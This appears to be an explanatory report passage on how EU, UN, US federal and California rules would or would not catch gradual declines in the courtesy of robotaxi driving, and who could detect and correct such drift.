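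But Article 15 will not apply directly to cars, because Article 2 exempts products under certain EU laws, including the one on vehicle approval, from most of the Act. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules about AI safety components, according to the text of Article 107 in DATUREX's *Amendment to Regulation (EU) 2018/858*. Most customer-service chatbots would fall outside Article 15 too, because they are not high-risk systems.

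The article does not yet apply, even to the cases it covers, because an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the amendment's text. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

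The most important new rules for vehicles are the first global rules for fully automated driving, which a UN forum approved in June 2026. UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) that they were expected to take effect in about a month. UN Regulation 185, the version for countries that approve vehicles before sale, can't enter into force before late January 2027, because the United Nations (2026) gave those countries six months to object in a notice dated 30 July.

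Under these rules, manufacturers have to run an audited safety management system, present an evidence-based argument that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, and monitor it in service. The draft set no numerical performance requirements, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers have to report "critical and significant occurrences", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. A crash would presumably qualify, but a gradual decline in courtesy probably would not, because there would be no single occurrence to report. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) found a similar weakness in earlier UN and EU rules, which did not make clear how to deal in practice with anything beyond accident statistics.

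The UN forum's experts also assume that cars do not learn on the road. Under a draft summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, retraining produces a new version, which the manufacturer must validate and assess again before releasing it as a controlled update. That would rule out online learning in the safety-critical parts of a car. The reassessment would catch drift from batch retraining only if it covered courtesy and compared the new version with versions older than the last one.

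The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of an AI medical device submit, along with the device, a plan for changing it after approval. The plan describes the intended changes, their risks and how the maker will test each one. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, those changes don't need a new application, but changes outside it may. Similarly, under the AI Act, a change that the provider planned in the initial assessment does not count as a substantial modification.

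A plan like this for a robotaxi might let the company adjust the gaps its cars leave in each city, provided that the rate of failures to yield stays within 10% of the first approved version's. Regulators would then have a fixed baseline, but the cars' behavior could still drift in ways the plan didn't measure.

The United States has no comparable federal rules for self-driving cars. According to GlobalAutoRegs, NHTSA is still accepting comments, until July 2027, on which topics its guidance should cover.

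California has gone further with individual violations. Since 1 July 2026, police officers who see a driverless car break a traffic rule have been able to issue a notice to its manufacturer. The manufacturer must pass the notice on to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent, according to the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reports that the department then investigates, and if the company can't fix the problem, the department can restrict, suspend or revoke its permit.

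These notices are the closest thing to an official record of how considerately robotaxis drive, but they are not a sensitive way to detect drift, because officers see only a tiny share of encounters. If a fleet received 40 notices for failing to yield one year and 50 the next, that 25% rise could easily be due to chance.

### Who would notice first, and who could act

The company is by far the best placed to notice drift first, because it has recordings of every encounter. A researcher filming a junction where robotaxis have 200 encounters a day would need almost two years of film for each release to detect a rise from 2.0 to 2.5 failures per 1,000 encounters. Detecting a doubling to 4.0 would take about two months of film for each release. So outsiders can detect a large change in one release, but they will miss a series of small ones unless the company shares its data.

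Passengers have little reason to report drift, since a pushier car gets them home sooner. Pedestrians and cyclists who encounter the cars every day are the most likely to notice it. In San Francisco in 2025, an engineering professor, residents and reporters all remarked on the change in Waymo's cars, but by then it was large enough for bystanders to see.

Inside Waymo, the Safety Board decides on releases, and the team that monitors the cars in the field can have all or part of the service suspended. Outside the company, California can restrict where the cars drive, as it did on freeways in November 2026, and NHTSA can press for a recall. These powers depend on a danger to the public or a breach of the rules, so a regulator has little basis for acting against a car that is inconsiderate but legal and safe.

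A regulator can take a fleet off the road, but it needs the company to supply software that restores how the cars used to drive. The company may not want to reinstall an old version, because that version lacks every safety fix made since. It would probably have to train a new version that keeps the fixes and drives as considerately as the old one. It can verify that the new version does so only if it still has the old software and the encounters to test both on.
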